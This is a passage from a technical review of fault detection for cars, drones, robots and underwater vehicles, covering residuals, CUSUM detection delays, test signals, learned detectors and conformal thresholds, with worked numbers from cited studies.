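The third calculation also lets a faulty sensor corrupt the estimate, and the gain sets how quickly this happens. If the speed sensor suddenly reads too high by $\beta$, and nothing else measures speed, the residual $n$ samples later is $\beta(1-K)^n$. With $K = 0.2$, the residual falls to 11% of the bias after 10 samples, or 0.1 seconds, because by then the estimate is almost as wrong as the sensor. A smaller gain keeps the fault visible for longer, but it also lets errors in the model build up.

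A parity relation serves a similar purpose without a running estimate. It checks whether the last few commands and measurements fit the model, for example whether the measured change in speed over half a second matches the braking during that time. Sheikhi and colleagues note that every parity relation has an equivalent observer, and suggest designing the check as a parity relation, which is simpler, and running it as an observer, which is easier to update in real time.

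### Finding the faulty component

One residual can show that something is wrong but rarely what. A bank of residuals can do both if each one responds to a different set of faults. For a car that does not turn as its steering command says it should, three comparisons are useful:

- $r_1$: the reading of the steering-rack sensor minus the angle predicted from the motor command
- $r_2$: the gyroscope reading minus the turn rate predicted from the rack angle and the speed
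- $r_3$: the gyroscope reading minus the turn rate calculated from the speed difference between the left and right wheels

In the table below, a 1 means the cause pushes the residual over its threshold. Engineers call each row a fault signature. The signatures leave out small side effects, such as the error that a faulty wheel-speed sensor adds to $r_2$.

| Cause | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
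| Steering motor at half strength | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands reach the motor late | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rack sensor reads off-centre | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gyroscope reads too low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel-speed sensor reads wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black ice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crosswind | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three sensor faults has its own signature, but a weak motor shares a signature with a late command, and ice shares one with a crosswind. The size and timing of the residuals can separate these pairs. A late command produces a residual only while the steering angle is changing, whereas a weak motor also produces one in a steady bend. The effect of ice grows with the steering angle, unlike that of a crosswind.

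The table also assumes that only one thing goes wrong at a time. A weak motor on an icy road gives 1, 1, 0, the same signature as a faulty rack sensor. In a simpler setting, *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) describes a test on a laboratory helicopter in which three independent faults started one after another. Each of three detectors responded to only one of the faults, so the pattern of alarms stayed readable as the faults accumulated.

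No filter can separate two faults that produce identical measurements. Sheikhi and colleagues give a general test for linear models. Let $H$ describe how the vehicle's unknown state and the disturbances enter the equations, $F_i$ the effect of fault $i$, and $\tilde{F}$ the effects of all the other faults. Fault $i$ can be isolated exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,H \;\; \tilde{F} \;\; F_i\,] > \operatorname{rank}\,[\,H \;\; \tilde{F}\,]$$

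In other words, the fault has to change the measurements in a way that no combination of unknown motion, disturbances and other faults could reproduce. To separate several faults that may occur together, the vehicle needs at least as many measured outputs as faults.

A steering offset and a weak steering motor can be hard to tell apart. If the wheels turn 4.5 degrees on a 5-degree command, the cause could be an offset of −0.5 degrees or a 10% loss of effectiveness. On a 1-degree command, the wheels would turn 0.5 degrees with the offset and 0.9 degrees with the loss. The monitor can therefore distinguish them if the steering command varies while the faults stay roughly constant. *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes a simulation in which a filter estimated both faults at once as they developed gradually. With separate estimates, the car can react to each fault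 instead of reacting conservatively to their combined effect.

Sheikhi and colleagues also describe a test of this idea on a real car, a Renault Grand Scenic owned by the Dutch research organisation TNO. The filter estimated an offset and a loss of effectiveness together within 0.15 seconds. If a steering fault accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s², the correction must start within 0.50 seconds, which would leave 0.35 seconds for the other steps before it.

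### The price of a quick alarm

A threshold on single residuals wastes information. One residual that is a standard deviation above zero means little, but 40 in a row that average a standard deviation above zero are strong evidence of a fault. The cumulative sum algorithm, or CUSUM, adds this evidence up. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give it as

$$W_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; W_k + \ln\frac{f_1(r_{k+1})}{f_0(r_{k+1})}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_k \ge b$$

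Here $f_0$ is the probability density of healthy residuals and $f_1$ that of faulty ones. The logarithm is positive when a residual is more likely with the fault than without it, and negative when it is less likely. For Gaussian residuals and a fault that shifts them by $\delta$ standard deviations, the logarithm is $\delta(z - \delta/2)$, where $z$ is the residual in standard deviations. With $\delta = 1$, each sample adds $z - 0.5$. While the car is healthy, the average step is −0.5, so the sum stays close to zero. After the fault, the average step is +0.5, and the sum climbs to the threshold. Without the maximum, the sum would fall far below zero during a long healthy drive, delaying the alarm when a fault occurred.

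The mathematician Gary Lorden showed what this costs. If $T_{\text{FA}}$ is the mean number of samples between false alarms, the delay in samples is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T_{\text{FA}}}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(f_1\|f_0)$ is the average of the logarithm above over faulty residuals, so it measures how much evidence each faulty sample adds on average. A threshold of $b = \ln T_{\text{FA}}$ is enough to keep false alarms as rare as required. After a fault, the sum climbs by an average of $D$ per sample, so it reaches the threshold in about $b/D$ samples. Lorden's delay is a worst case over when the fault starts and what the residuals did beforehand. Lorden proved that no detector can do better than CUSUM by this measure as false alarms become very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee summarise later proofs that CUSUM is optimal by the same measure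 at any false-alarm rate.

For a Gaussian residual whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. At 100 samples a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours is one per $3.6 \times 10^8$ samples, a number whose natural logarithm is 19.7. A shift of one standard deviation therefore takes about 19.7/0.5 ≈ 39 samples, or 0.39 seconds, to detect. The last column of the table shows the average delay of a threshold on single residuals with the same false alarm rate.

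| Shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM, one false alarm per 1,000 hours | CUSUM, one per million hours | Single-residual threshold, one per 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.6 s | 2.1 s | 57 hours |
| 1 | 0.39 s | 0.53 s | 4.1 hours |
| 3 | 0.04 s | 0.06 s | 4.3 s |

Detection delay depends on the logarithm of the false alarm rate, so making false alarms 1,000 times rarer raises the delay only from 0.39 to 0.53 seconds. Small faults take much longer to detect, since halving the shift quadruples the delay. Halving the sensor noise therefore speeds up detection far more than allowing more false alarms does.

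Lowering the false alarm rate can make detection too slow, even when it adds little delay. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with 100 monitors each, one false alarm per monitor every 1,000 hours would mean 100 false alarms for every hour the whole fleet drives. At one per million hours, the fleet would have one false alarm every 10 hours. But detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take 0.53 seconds, and the steering fault above allows only 0.50 seconds.

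### Where the assumptions break down

These delays are calculated assuming that residuals are independent and Gaussian, the model is correct, and the fault shifts the residuals by a known, constant amount. None of these assumptions holds exactly in a real car.

If the model is right, the residuals of a Kalman filter are independent. Anything missing from the model, such as the slope of the road, tends to push many residuals in a row the same way, and CUSUM then counts the same evidence repeatedly. For example, if neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5 that fades over later samples, the detector designed for one false alarm per 1,000 hours produces one every minute or two. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of CUSUM that uses the probability of each residual given the earlier ones. This version restores the logarithmic relation if engineers know how the residuals depend on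 each other.

Heavy-tailed noise contains more extreme values than Gaussian noise. A pothole that produces one residual of 21 standard deviations triggers the alarm by itself, because it adds 20.5 to a sum with a threshold of 19.7. Limiting every residual to three standard deviations prevents this. Each sample then adds at most 2.5, so an alarm takes at least eight samples. The limit hardly delays the detection of small faults, but large ones take 0.08 seconds to detect instead of 0.01.

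An error in the model can have the same effect on the residuals as a fault. If the error shifts healthy residuals by half a standard deviation, the CUSUM for $\delta = 1$ no longer drifts downwards, and random variation carries it to the threshold in about 4 seconds. Speed is a common source of such errors because a car responds differently to steering at different speeds. *Real-time Fault Estimation for a Class of Discrete-Time Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2021) describes a filter that adjusts to the current speed and compares it with one built for a constant 19 m/s. The simulated fault was a steering offset of 0.1 degrees, which a modest error in the model could hide.

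Recorded driving data can reduce the problem. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a method that runs the model against data from a fault-free vehicle and records the mismatch. It then searches for the filter that lets through as little of this mismatch as possible while still responding to faults by at least a set amount. The result depends on the data, so a filter tuned on dry roads may still produce false alarms in snow.

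Engineers rarely know the size of a fault in advance. If a detector is tuned for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is 0.5, the delay is about 4 seconds, compared with 1.6 for a correctly tuned detector. If the real shift is 0.4, the delay is about half a minute. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test avoids this by estimating the size of the fault from the residuals and testing for a fault of that size. Lorden showed that, as false alarms become rare, its delay approaches that of a detector tuned to the true size. However, the GLR test has no simple update rule like CUSUM's, so it has to reprocess past samples, usually within a limited window. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that a detector designed for the hardest fault to detect in a given range is easier to run, and can detect faults sooner than the GLR test when the limit on false alarms is moderate.

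The shift may also fade before the sum reaches the threshold. In the speed example, a bias of three standard deviations adds 4.5 to the sum at first, but the filter absorbs 20% of the remaining bias at every sample. The bias can therefore add only about $4.5/(1 - 0.8^2) = 12.5$ in total, well short of the threshold of 19.7, so the detector will usually miss a fault that it would find in 0.04 seconds if the shift lasted. The GLR method in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (Münster, Brøndt and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the Kalman filter changes the effect of a fault from one sample to the next, and looks for that changing pattern. This makes the best use of the available evidence but doesn't add to it, so finding the bias reliably would take a smaller gain or another sensor.

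### How feedback hides a fault

A controller corrects the symptoms of a fault along with everything else that pushes the car off course. Let an actuator fault add $f$ to the command $u$, so that the car's deviation from its path is $y = g(u + f)$, and let the controller respond with $u = -ky$. Solving for the deviation and the command gives

$$y = \frac{gf}{1 + gk}, \qquad u = -\frac{gk}{1 + gk}\,f$$

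With $gk = 9$, feedback cuts the deviation to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, so a monitor that measures only how well the car follows its path has little to detect. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) warns that a controller can hold a system steady in this way while the system's condition worsens, until instability suddenly becomes apparent.

The literature appears to disagree about whether feedback also makes detection harder. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* states that it does, because feedback weakens the effect of a fault. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) contains a proof that, for its class of models, the effect of a fault stays separate from the system's normal response, so the residual is sufficient to detect it. The equations above show how both can be true.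 The fault has not disappeared but moved into the command, which now contains a correction of $-0.9f$. A residual that uses the actual command recovers the whole fault:

$$r = y - gu = gf$$

This works for an additive fault and an accurate model. But on a straight road, where the car needs only small corrections, a steering motor that has lost 20% of its effectiveness produces a tiny residual. Sheikhi and colleagues make the same distinction. With a perfect linear model, the command does not affect how well a filter estimates an additive fault, but it does affect the estimate when the fault is multiplicative or the model has errors.

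Sensor faults are more dangerous in a feedback loop because the controller acts on the false reading. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that feed false signals to sensors, gives the example of a camera stabiliser that overcompensates for a faulty motion sensor and shakes the camera. But *SoK* also notes that feedback makes readings more predictable, since they largely depend on the controller's earlier commands. This helps a monitor that compares readings with a model's predictions.

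### Test signals

If normal driving does not reveal a fault, the controller can add a small test signal to its commands. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) calls this active fault diagnosis, as opposed to passive diagnosis, which uses only the commands the vehicle would send anyway. The test signal should disturb the vehicle as little as possible.

Lorden's formula shows why a small signal can help so much. If the steering motor has lost 20% of its strength and the typical (root-mean-square) command on a straight road is 0.05 degrees, the fault changes the steering angle by 0.01 degrees. With a residual whose standard deviation is 0.025 degrees, each sample adds $0.01^2/(2 \times 0.025^2) = 0.08$ to the evidence on average, so the detection delay is 19.7/0.08 = 246 samples, or 2.5 seconds. A wobble that triples the typical command to 0.15 degrees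 makes the evidence grow nine times as fast and cuts the delay to 0.27 seconds. It also causes a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 m/s² at 20 m/s, which passengers would probably notice.

A car with two steering motors can lessen this problem. The computer adds a small test torque to motor A and subtracts the same torque from motor B. If both motors work normally, the two torques cancel and the wheels stay still. If A has lost 20% of its strength, a fifth of the test torque is left over and moves the wheels slightly, and the rack sensor can measure this movement.

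Münster and colleagues tested designed signals on a simulated chain of six masses connected by springs, with 50 measurements a second for 16 seconds. In one set of 100 runs, three springs lost 0.5% of their stiffness after 150 samples. Passive monitoring detected the fault in 62% of runs, with a mean delay of 320 samples, or 6.4 seconds. With a test signal replanned at every step, the monitor detected the fault in all runs, with a mean delay of 158 samples, or 3.2 seconds. The passive mean understates the delay because it leaves out the 38% of runs in which the monitor missed the fault.

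Replanning the signal helped less when faults were large. When the springs lost 5% of their stiffness, both approaches found the fault every time, passive monitoring in 30 samples and the replanned signal in 18. A good signal was harder to design without knowing where the fault would be. With a 0.5% loss in one unknown spring and vibrations of changing frequency, passive monitoring found the fault 15% of the time and the replanned signal 68% of the time. The simulation allowed a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs, or about one every 5 minutes, which would be far too many for a car.

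Sometimes a test signal is essential. In *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) simulated a feedback-controlled system that could behave according to any of five very similar models, for example one healthy and four faulty. Without a test signal, the program could not reliably tell which model was correct. With a test signal small enough that the system still roughly followed its target, the program identified the correct model with near certainty after 400 steps.

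Calculating the signal also takes time. In other simulations by Noom and colleagues, with no feedback controller, it took a laptop processor an average of 11 to 928 milliseconds per measurement, depending on the method and the limits on the signal. A car that samples 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds between measurements. It could instead use a signal prepared in advance, but Münster and colleagues found that this works less well when conditions change. When the vibration frequency drifted, their prepared signal fell out of sync with the vibrations, and the mean delay was 334 samples, compared with 195 for the replanned signal.

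The choice of input signal can matter more than the choice of detector. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) describes a simulated fault that took one step to detect with some constant inputs and at least 42 with others. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) explains that when the model's prediction of an input's effect is uncertain, a larger input also requires a higher alarm threshold. If the threshold rises faster than the effect of the fault, the larger input makes the fault harder to detect.

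Engineers can put the cost and the benefit into one calculation. The method in *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) waits until the system is steady and then chooses target values $v_i$ close to the desired value $r$ by minimising

$$\Omega \sum_i \|v_i - r\|^2 + (1 - \Omega)\,J_d \qquad \text{with } \|v_i - r\| \le \vartheta$$

The first term measures the loss in control performance, and $J_d$ measures how poorly the signal would reveal a fault. The weight $\Omega$ balances the two, and $\vartheta$ limits how far the target may move. For a car, this limit could depend on the traffic, allowing larger tests on an empty road and none beside a lorry.

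### Delays measured on a robot

In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) measured detection delays on a small two-wheeled robot driving around obstacles at about 5 cm/s. The robot had a wheel encoder (which measures how far each wheel turns), a lidar and an indoor positioning system. They studied deliberate attacks, but several, such as a jammed wheel and a cut lidar cable, were physically the same as faults, and their detector does not distinguish the two.

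The detector runs several estimators in parallel, each of which assumes that a different sensor is correct. Each estimator compares its assumed-correct sensor with the predicted motion to work out whether the wheels followed their commands, then corrects the prediction and checks the other sensors against it. The detector accepts the estimator whose assumptions best fit the data. Unlike majority voting, this can work when two of the three sensors are wrong. The detector identified the right sensors in all three experiments with two sensors compromised at once.

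The mean detection delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for actuator attacks. The jammed wheel took longest to detect, at 0.76 seconds. Most of the delay came from the decision rule, which required two positive results in a row to report a sensor attack and three out of six to report an actuator attack. The test statistic usually crossed its threshold at the next control step after an attack began. A car's control loop typically runs faster, so the same number of steps would take less time.

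The error rates are harder to apply to a car. On average, 0.86% of time steps were false positives and 0.97% were false negatives. Many of these errors fell at the start or end of an attack, where a window inevitably lags, so they are less worrying than they seem. But 20 short experiments cannot show whether a detector would run for 1,000 hours without a false alarm.

Shifts of less than 2 cm in the measured position did not trigger an alarm, nor did changes in wheel speed of less than 0.6 cm/s, about 12% of the robot's speed. Guo and colleagues argue that such changes do little harm because the controller stops their effects from building up. That is reasonable for a slow robot, but a car that lost 12% of its braking force would need more distance to stop. A CUSUM detector could find smaller changes than a short window can, because it adds up evidence for as long as the change lasts.

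## Detecting faults with neural networks

Residuals are easy to calculate when engineers have accurate equations for the vehicle, but they have no such equations for the vibration of a chipped propeller, the drag on an awkwardly shaped underwater vehicle, or the next image from a camera. A neural network can learn to predict these from recorded data. It can also learn which features of an image or lidar scan change when a sensor fails, such as the blur from a dirty lens. However, the detector depends on its training data, and data from broken vehicles are scarce.

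Most studies of learned detectors report accuracy, the share of samples that the detector labels correctly. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which is about networks of fixed sensors, argues that the first alarm matters more because that is when someone acts. It counts an alarm before the fault starts as false and a fault with no alarm as a miss. Otherwise, it measures the delay from the start of the fault to the first alarm. A detector that labels 99% of samples correctly can still do badly on these measures, because at 100 samples a second its errors could cause a false alarm every second.

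### Damaged propellers on real drones

*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (Khushiyant, 2026) compared detectors on 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone, with 5% or 10% blade damage. Each test used a flight the detector had not trained on. The score was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faulty sample above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

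| Detector | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood-ratio test on rotor frequencies | 0.862 |
| Autoencoder | 0.753 |
| CUSUM | 0.708 |
| Autoencoder with memory (LSTM) | 0.551 |

The best-performing method was a test that compares how well two statistical models, one of healthy rotors and one of damaged rotors, explain the signal at frequencies tied to the rotors' rotation. It did better than a neural network, seemingly because, with only 18 flights to learn from, knowing which frequencies to examine helped more than a network's flexibility. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test found 93% of significant damage and 81% of subtle damage. When it added up the evidence over each flight, it found every fault and classified 94% of flights correctly, which would be 17 of 18, with one healthy flight wrongly flagged.

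*A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy for a convolutional network, which slides small filters along its input to find patterns. On real flights with broken blade tips, the network identified the damaged rotor more than 99% of the time from one-second windows of data. It also estimated the damage to within 1% in about 96% of cases. High accuracy in simulation may not carry over to real flights. Sarker and colleagues describe an earlier classifier by Tong and colleagues that scored over 99% in simulation but 76.3% on real indoor flights.

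Simple rules may be better than a neural network for detecting complete rotor failure, because a drone that loses a rotor can be on its side in 0.21 seconds. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes rules that detected an abnormal motor speed in 0.028 seconds and an abnormal thrust command in 0.184 seconds, with no misses or false alarms in the reported tests. A network with a one-second window might react before the fault fills that window, but its accuracy doesn't measure how quickly it reacts. Networks are more useful for detecting a chipped blade, because no single threshold reveals the damage and there is time to collect evidence.

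### Learned models that supply residuals

The learned design closest to classical practice uses a neural network only to predict the next measurement. The network is trained on data from a healthy vehicle and makes its prediction from recent commands and measurements. The monitor then calculates the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. The main weakness is that a healthy vehicle can also produce large residuals in unfamiliar conditions.

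Engineers can limit this problem by keeping the equations they trust and learning only the rest. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and estimates its own uncertainty. In the experiments, researchers weakened one thruster while the vehicle followed a set path. With the learned correction, a GLR test quickly found the fault and its size. Without the correction, the test statistics for several thrusters crossed the alarm threshold before the fault started. The faulty thruster's statistic crossed the threshold when the fault began, but the estimate of the fault's size was wrong.

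*Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) presents an observer built around a neural network. "Autonomous" here is a mathematical term for a system without outside commands, so the method does not yet cover a car that is being steered. The observer feeds the sensor measurements into a larger set of variables that obey simple linear equations. The network, trained on fault-free simulations, converts these variables into an estimate of the system's state, which gives a predicted reading for every sensor.

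An alarm sounds when a residual exceeds a calculated limit. The limit allows for sensor noise, disturbances passing through the observer, and the largest error the network made on test data. The network may make larger errors in states that the test data did not include, and the allowance for network error would then be too small.

Finding the faulty sensor is harder, because one bad reading corrupts the shared estimate and raises the residuals of healthy sensors too. Cao and colleagues therefore look at how fast each residual changes:

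$$\tilde r_i(t_k) = \left|\frac{r_i(t_k) - r_i(t_{k-1})}{\delta}\right|$$

Here $\delta$ is the time between samples. A sudden fault produces a spike in the faulty sensor's own $\tilde r_i$. In simulations of ten linked oscillators, five of them measured, the method identified a dead sensor and two sensors that failed at different times. A smooth fault triggered the alarm, but the method could not identify the faulty sensor because the observer tracked the false reading and the residual shrank. A Kalman filter absorbs a sensor bias in much the same way, so replacing the equations with a network does not remove this weakness.

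Vehicles that use learned components extensively for other tasks may still detect faults with ordinary residuals, the differences between sensor readings and an estimator's predictions. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing car that does this. Moderate residuals put the car in a degraded mode. It makes an emergency stop if the residuals for satellite positioning and lidar both exceed their critical limits, but not if only one does.

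### Classifiers trained on labelled faults

A classifier identifies the fault directly, without the prediction step. It takes a window of recent measurements and outputs a probability for each fault on a list. Training requires correctly labeled examples, which usually come from simulation, where engineers can make a motor fail repeatedly. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses such a classifier on a walking robot to choose a control program suited to the failed actuator. A classifier needs a window because a single measurement often cannot distinguish a fault from a brief disturbance, such as a leg lagging for an instant after hitting a stone.

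A neural network can detect a fault soon after it begins. In the driving simulation of *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025), a car's measurement of another car's position began to drift at time step 4. The network detected the fault at step 7, once the other car seemed to accelerate in a way that normal drivers don't. It also estimated the correct position, so the merging car could keep its speed and go first.

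*Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for detecting stuck sensors, which conventional limit checks miss if the stuck value is within the normal range. The simulated spacecraft had an accelerometer and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which here measured rotation. The network received the last 180 samples from both, along with their rates of change. It needed both sensors because a working IMU also gives a flat signal in straight flight, while the accelerometer reading still changes with local gravity.

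The network missed 5.0% of accelerometer faults and 13.8% of IMU faults. Most detection delays were under 5 samples, but the spacecraft reacted only after 27 positive results in a row. In a car that takes 100 samples a second, that wait alone would last 0.27 seconds, more than half of the 0.50 seconds available for a steering fault of 3 m/s². The wait kept false alarms down, and 99% of the reactions were justified.

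That 99% figure depends on how often faults occur. The simulated faults were only a few hundred samples apart, so one false reaction per hundred faults means one every few tens of thousands of samples, or every few minutes at 100 samples a second. At that rate, almost every reaction would be false in a car that goes years between faults.

### Autoencoders trained on healthy data

An autoencoder avoids the need for fault data. One half of the network, $E$, compresses a window of measurements $x$ into a few numbers, and the other half, $D$, reconstructs the window from them. Training on healthy data minimises the reconstruction error

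$$e(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

An autoencoder trained on data from a healthy vehicle compresses sensor readings into a few numbers, then reconstructs the readings from them. With so few numbers, it should learn the normal patterns, such as the link between steering angle and turn rate, and reconstruct anything else badly. A large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

Training doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will reconstruct faulty data worse than healthy data. If a speed sensor sticks during a steady motorway drive, its readings still look healthy and the autoencoder reconstructs them well. An unusual but harmless manoeuvre may produce a large error. In Khushiyant's comparison, the AUC was 0.551, barely better than chance, possibly because ordinary manoeuvres changed the signals more than a chipped blade did. The alarm also doesn't directly indicate the cause, so an autoencoder is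 better suited to a first check than to choosing a reaction.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data without assuming that the scores are Gaussian or that the network is accurate. For a fault detector, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained detector on $n$ healthy samples that it did not train on, and record the scores.
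2. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$.

A new healthy sample then satisfies

$$P(s_{\text{new}} > q) \le \alpha$$

The proof uses the fact that if the new sample comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 existing scores and $\alpha = 1\%$, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score, and the new score has a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking above it.

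Keeping false alarms rare requires a lot of calibration data. Step 3 works only if $n + 1 \ge 1/\alpha$, because otherwise the list has no score at the required position. At 100 samples a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means $\alpha = 1/(3.6 \times 10^8)$, so calibration alone takes 1,000 hours of healthy driving. Even this figure is optimistic, because neighbouring samples resemble each other, which violates the condition that their order is irrelevant.

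The guarantee also requires new data to resemble the calibration data, and a fault violates this condition. This is not a problem for a threshold calibrated on a healthy vehicle, because the alarm is meant to detect unusual scores. But the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed faults. Snow also violates the condition and can cause far more false alarms than $\alpha$ allows. The condition matters most when engineers use conformal prediction for a vehicle that is already damaged, because the vehicle then depends on the guarantee but loses it if the fault is unlike those in the calibration data.

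### When the average hides a weak group

In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) applied the method to damaged cars. Their network takes a fault diagnosis from another monitor, rather than detecting faults itself, and predicts an interval for how far the car will stray from its planned path. They trained and tested it on 33,300 simulated manoeuvres with healthy, weakened and failed actuators, aiming for 90% coverage, meaning that the intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

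| Calibration | All roads | Gentle curvature | Sharper curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for all data | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate for each group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

The single calibration met its 10% error target on average, but in sharper bends it was wrong 15.2% of the time. Calibrating each group separately, a method called equalized coverage, fixed this by widening the intervals for bends.

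Reuter and colleagues grouped the data by road curvature, but coverage can also vary with fault state. Suppose 95% of the data come from healthy cars, with 92% coverage, and 5% from cars with a weak steering motor, with 52% coverage. The average is $0.95 \times 92 + 0.05 \times 52 = 90\%$, which meets a 90% target even though the prediction fails about half the time for the cars with weak motors, which are the ones that need it. In the study's statistical tests, a marker for severe faults was more strongly linked to uneven prediction errors than curvature was. Grouping by curvature still gave the best predictor, so the table doesn't show the coverage for severe faults.

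Calibrating separately for each fault state requires enough data from each state and a detector that identifies the car's current state. If the detector misses a weak motor, the car uses the interval for healthy cars.

### A second monitor on the BlueROV2

Conformal prediction can also help decide whether to trust a classifier's output. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) tested this in simulation on the BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters. Once a second, a network received each thruster's command and measured speed, along with the commanded change of heading. It chose one of 22 labels: healthy, a weak vertical thruster, or one of five levels of damage to each of the four horizontal thrusters. The training data came from 349 simulated missions.

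A second network turns each input $x$ into a point $v$, placed so that examples of the same fault lie close together. The monitor then calculates how poorly the input fits a label $y$:

$$a(x, y) = \frac{\text{distance from } v \text{ to the centre of } y}{\text{distance from } v \text{ to the nearest other centre}}$$

The label's credibility is the share of calibration examples with a score at least this high. If the distances are 1 and 4, the score is 0.25, and if 60% of the calibration examples score 0.25 or more, the credibility is 0.6. The monitor also calculates a confidence, which is one minus the highest credibility of any other label. It accepts the classifier's output if

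$$0.9 \times \text{credibility} - 0.3 \times \text{confidence} > -0.1$$

The minus sign before confidence is odd because it means the output must have a higher credibility when no rival label is plausible (above 0.22) than when there is a strong rival. Stojcsics and colleagues chose the weights using a search on eight test missions, so the sign may be an accident of that small sample.

Reported recall rose from 84.05% to 98.37% while the monitor rejected 12.54% of outputs. Recall normally means the share of faults detected, which a monitor cannot raise by only rejecting outputs. The figures are consistent if 98.37% is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the monitor accepted. In that case, the vehicle acted on a wrong output about 5% of the time instead of 16%, and the monitor rejected a correct output just over 1% of the time. That is still a useful improvement. By comparison,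 requiring the classifier's own probability to exceed 0.99 rejected 81% of outputs, most of them correct.

The underwater vehicle shifted thrust away from the damaged thruster an average of 2.42 seconds after the fault, or two to three samples. It failed to finish 6 of 60 missions, compared with 27 of 60 without fault detection. A delay of about 2.4 seconds is acceptable for a slow underwater vehicle but too long for a car drifting out of its lane.

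When the monitor rejects an output, the vehicle keeps driving as if it had no fault. This prevents unnecessary reactions, but the vehicle can also fail to react to an unfamiliar fault that caused the rejection. A separate "unknown fault" result that makes the vehicle slow down would make better use of the rejection.

### Faults missing from the training data

A classifier can only assign probabilities to the labels it was trained on, so it gives a new type of fault one of those labels. A network that only distinguishes "healthy" from "faulty" is more likely to classify a new fault correctly, if the fault disturbs the vehicle in a similar way to the known ones. Lubiniecki (2025), in *MPC-Based Vehicle Trajectory Tracking Using Machine Learning for Parameter Optimization*, tested four such networks on a simulated car driving around racetracks. Their inputs were twelve signals, including the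 car's deviation from its path, the steering command and the turn rate.

The training data contained healthy laps and laps with 750 kg of extra weight, a steering offset or a dragging brake. The networks labelled at least 98% of samples correctly when the car had one of these problems. They then faced three conditions that were absent from training:

| New condition | Samples labelled correctly |
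| --- | --- |
| Punctured tyre | 77.5–93.3% |
| Wind of 20 m/s | 83.1–89.4% |
| Controller's value for the car's rotational inertia wrong by 75% | 78.7–98.3% |

The ranges cover all four networks, three tracks and several driving styles. They are better than one might expect, but they slightly overstate the networks' performance because Lubiniecki chose each alarm threshold to minimise errors on the test laps, which nobody can do for a fault they have not seen. Wind is also a disturbance rather than a fault, and raising an alarm in every gale would be a nuisance.

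Gaps in the healthy training data also caused errors. At the Hockenheimring, the networks repeatedly raised a false alarm at one slow corner, probably because the training laps contained few slow corners. One network labelled only 95.7% of healthy samples there correctly, which at 100 samples a second means about four false positives a second on average.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) describes a network that is trained on fault data in advance and keeps adjusting its last layer while the vehicle operates. This could help with a new mixture of familiar effects, but the earlier layers stay fixed, so it may not help with a fault that produces an entirely new pattern.

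### When a learned controller hides the fault

Feedback makes faults harder to detect with a monitor that measures only how well the car follows its path, and a controller that learns can make them harder still to detect. Lubiniecki tested this with a controller that keeps adjusting its model of the car to reduce path errors. The table shows the share of samples in which the simplest of the four networks correctly detected a problem.

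| Track | Extra weight, standard controller | Extra weight, learning controller | Wrong inertia, standard controller | Wrong inertia, learning controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algarve | 99.7% | 54.4% | 98.4% | 60.6% |
| Hockenheim | 99.7% | 67.7% | 87.8% | 44.5% |
| Thunderhill | 99.7% | 52.9% | 86.7% | 32.9% |

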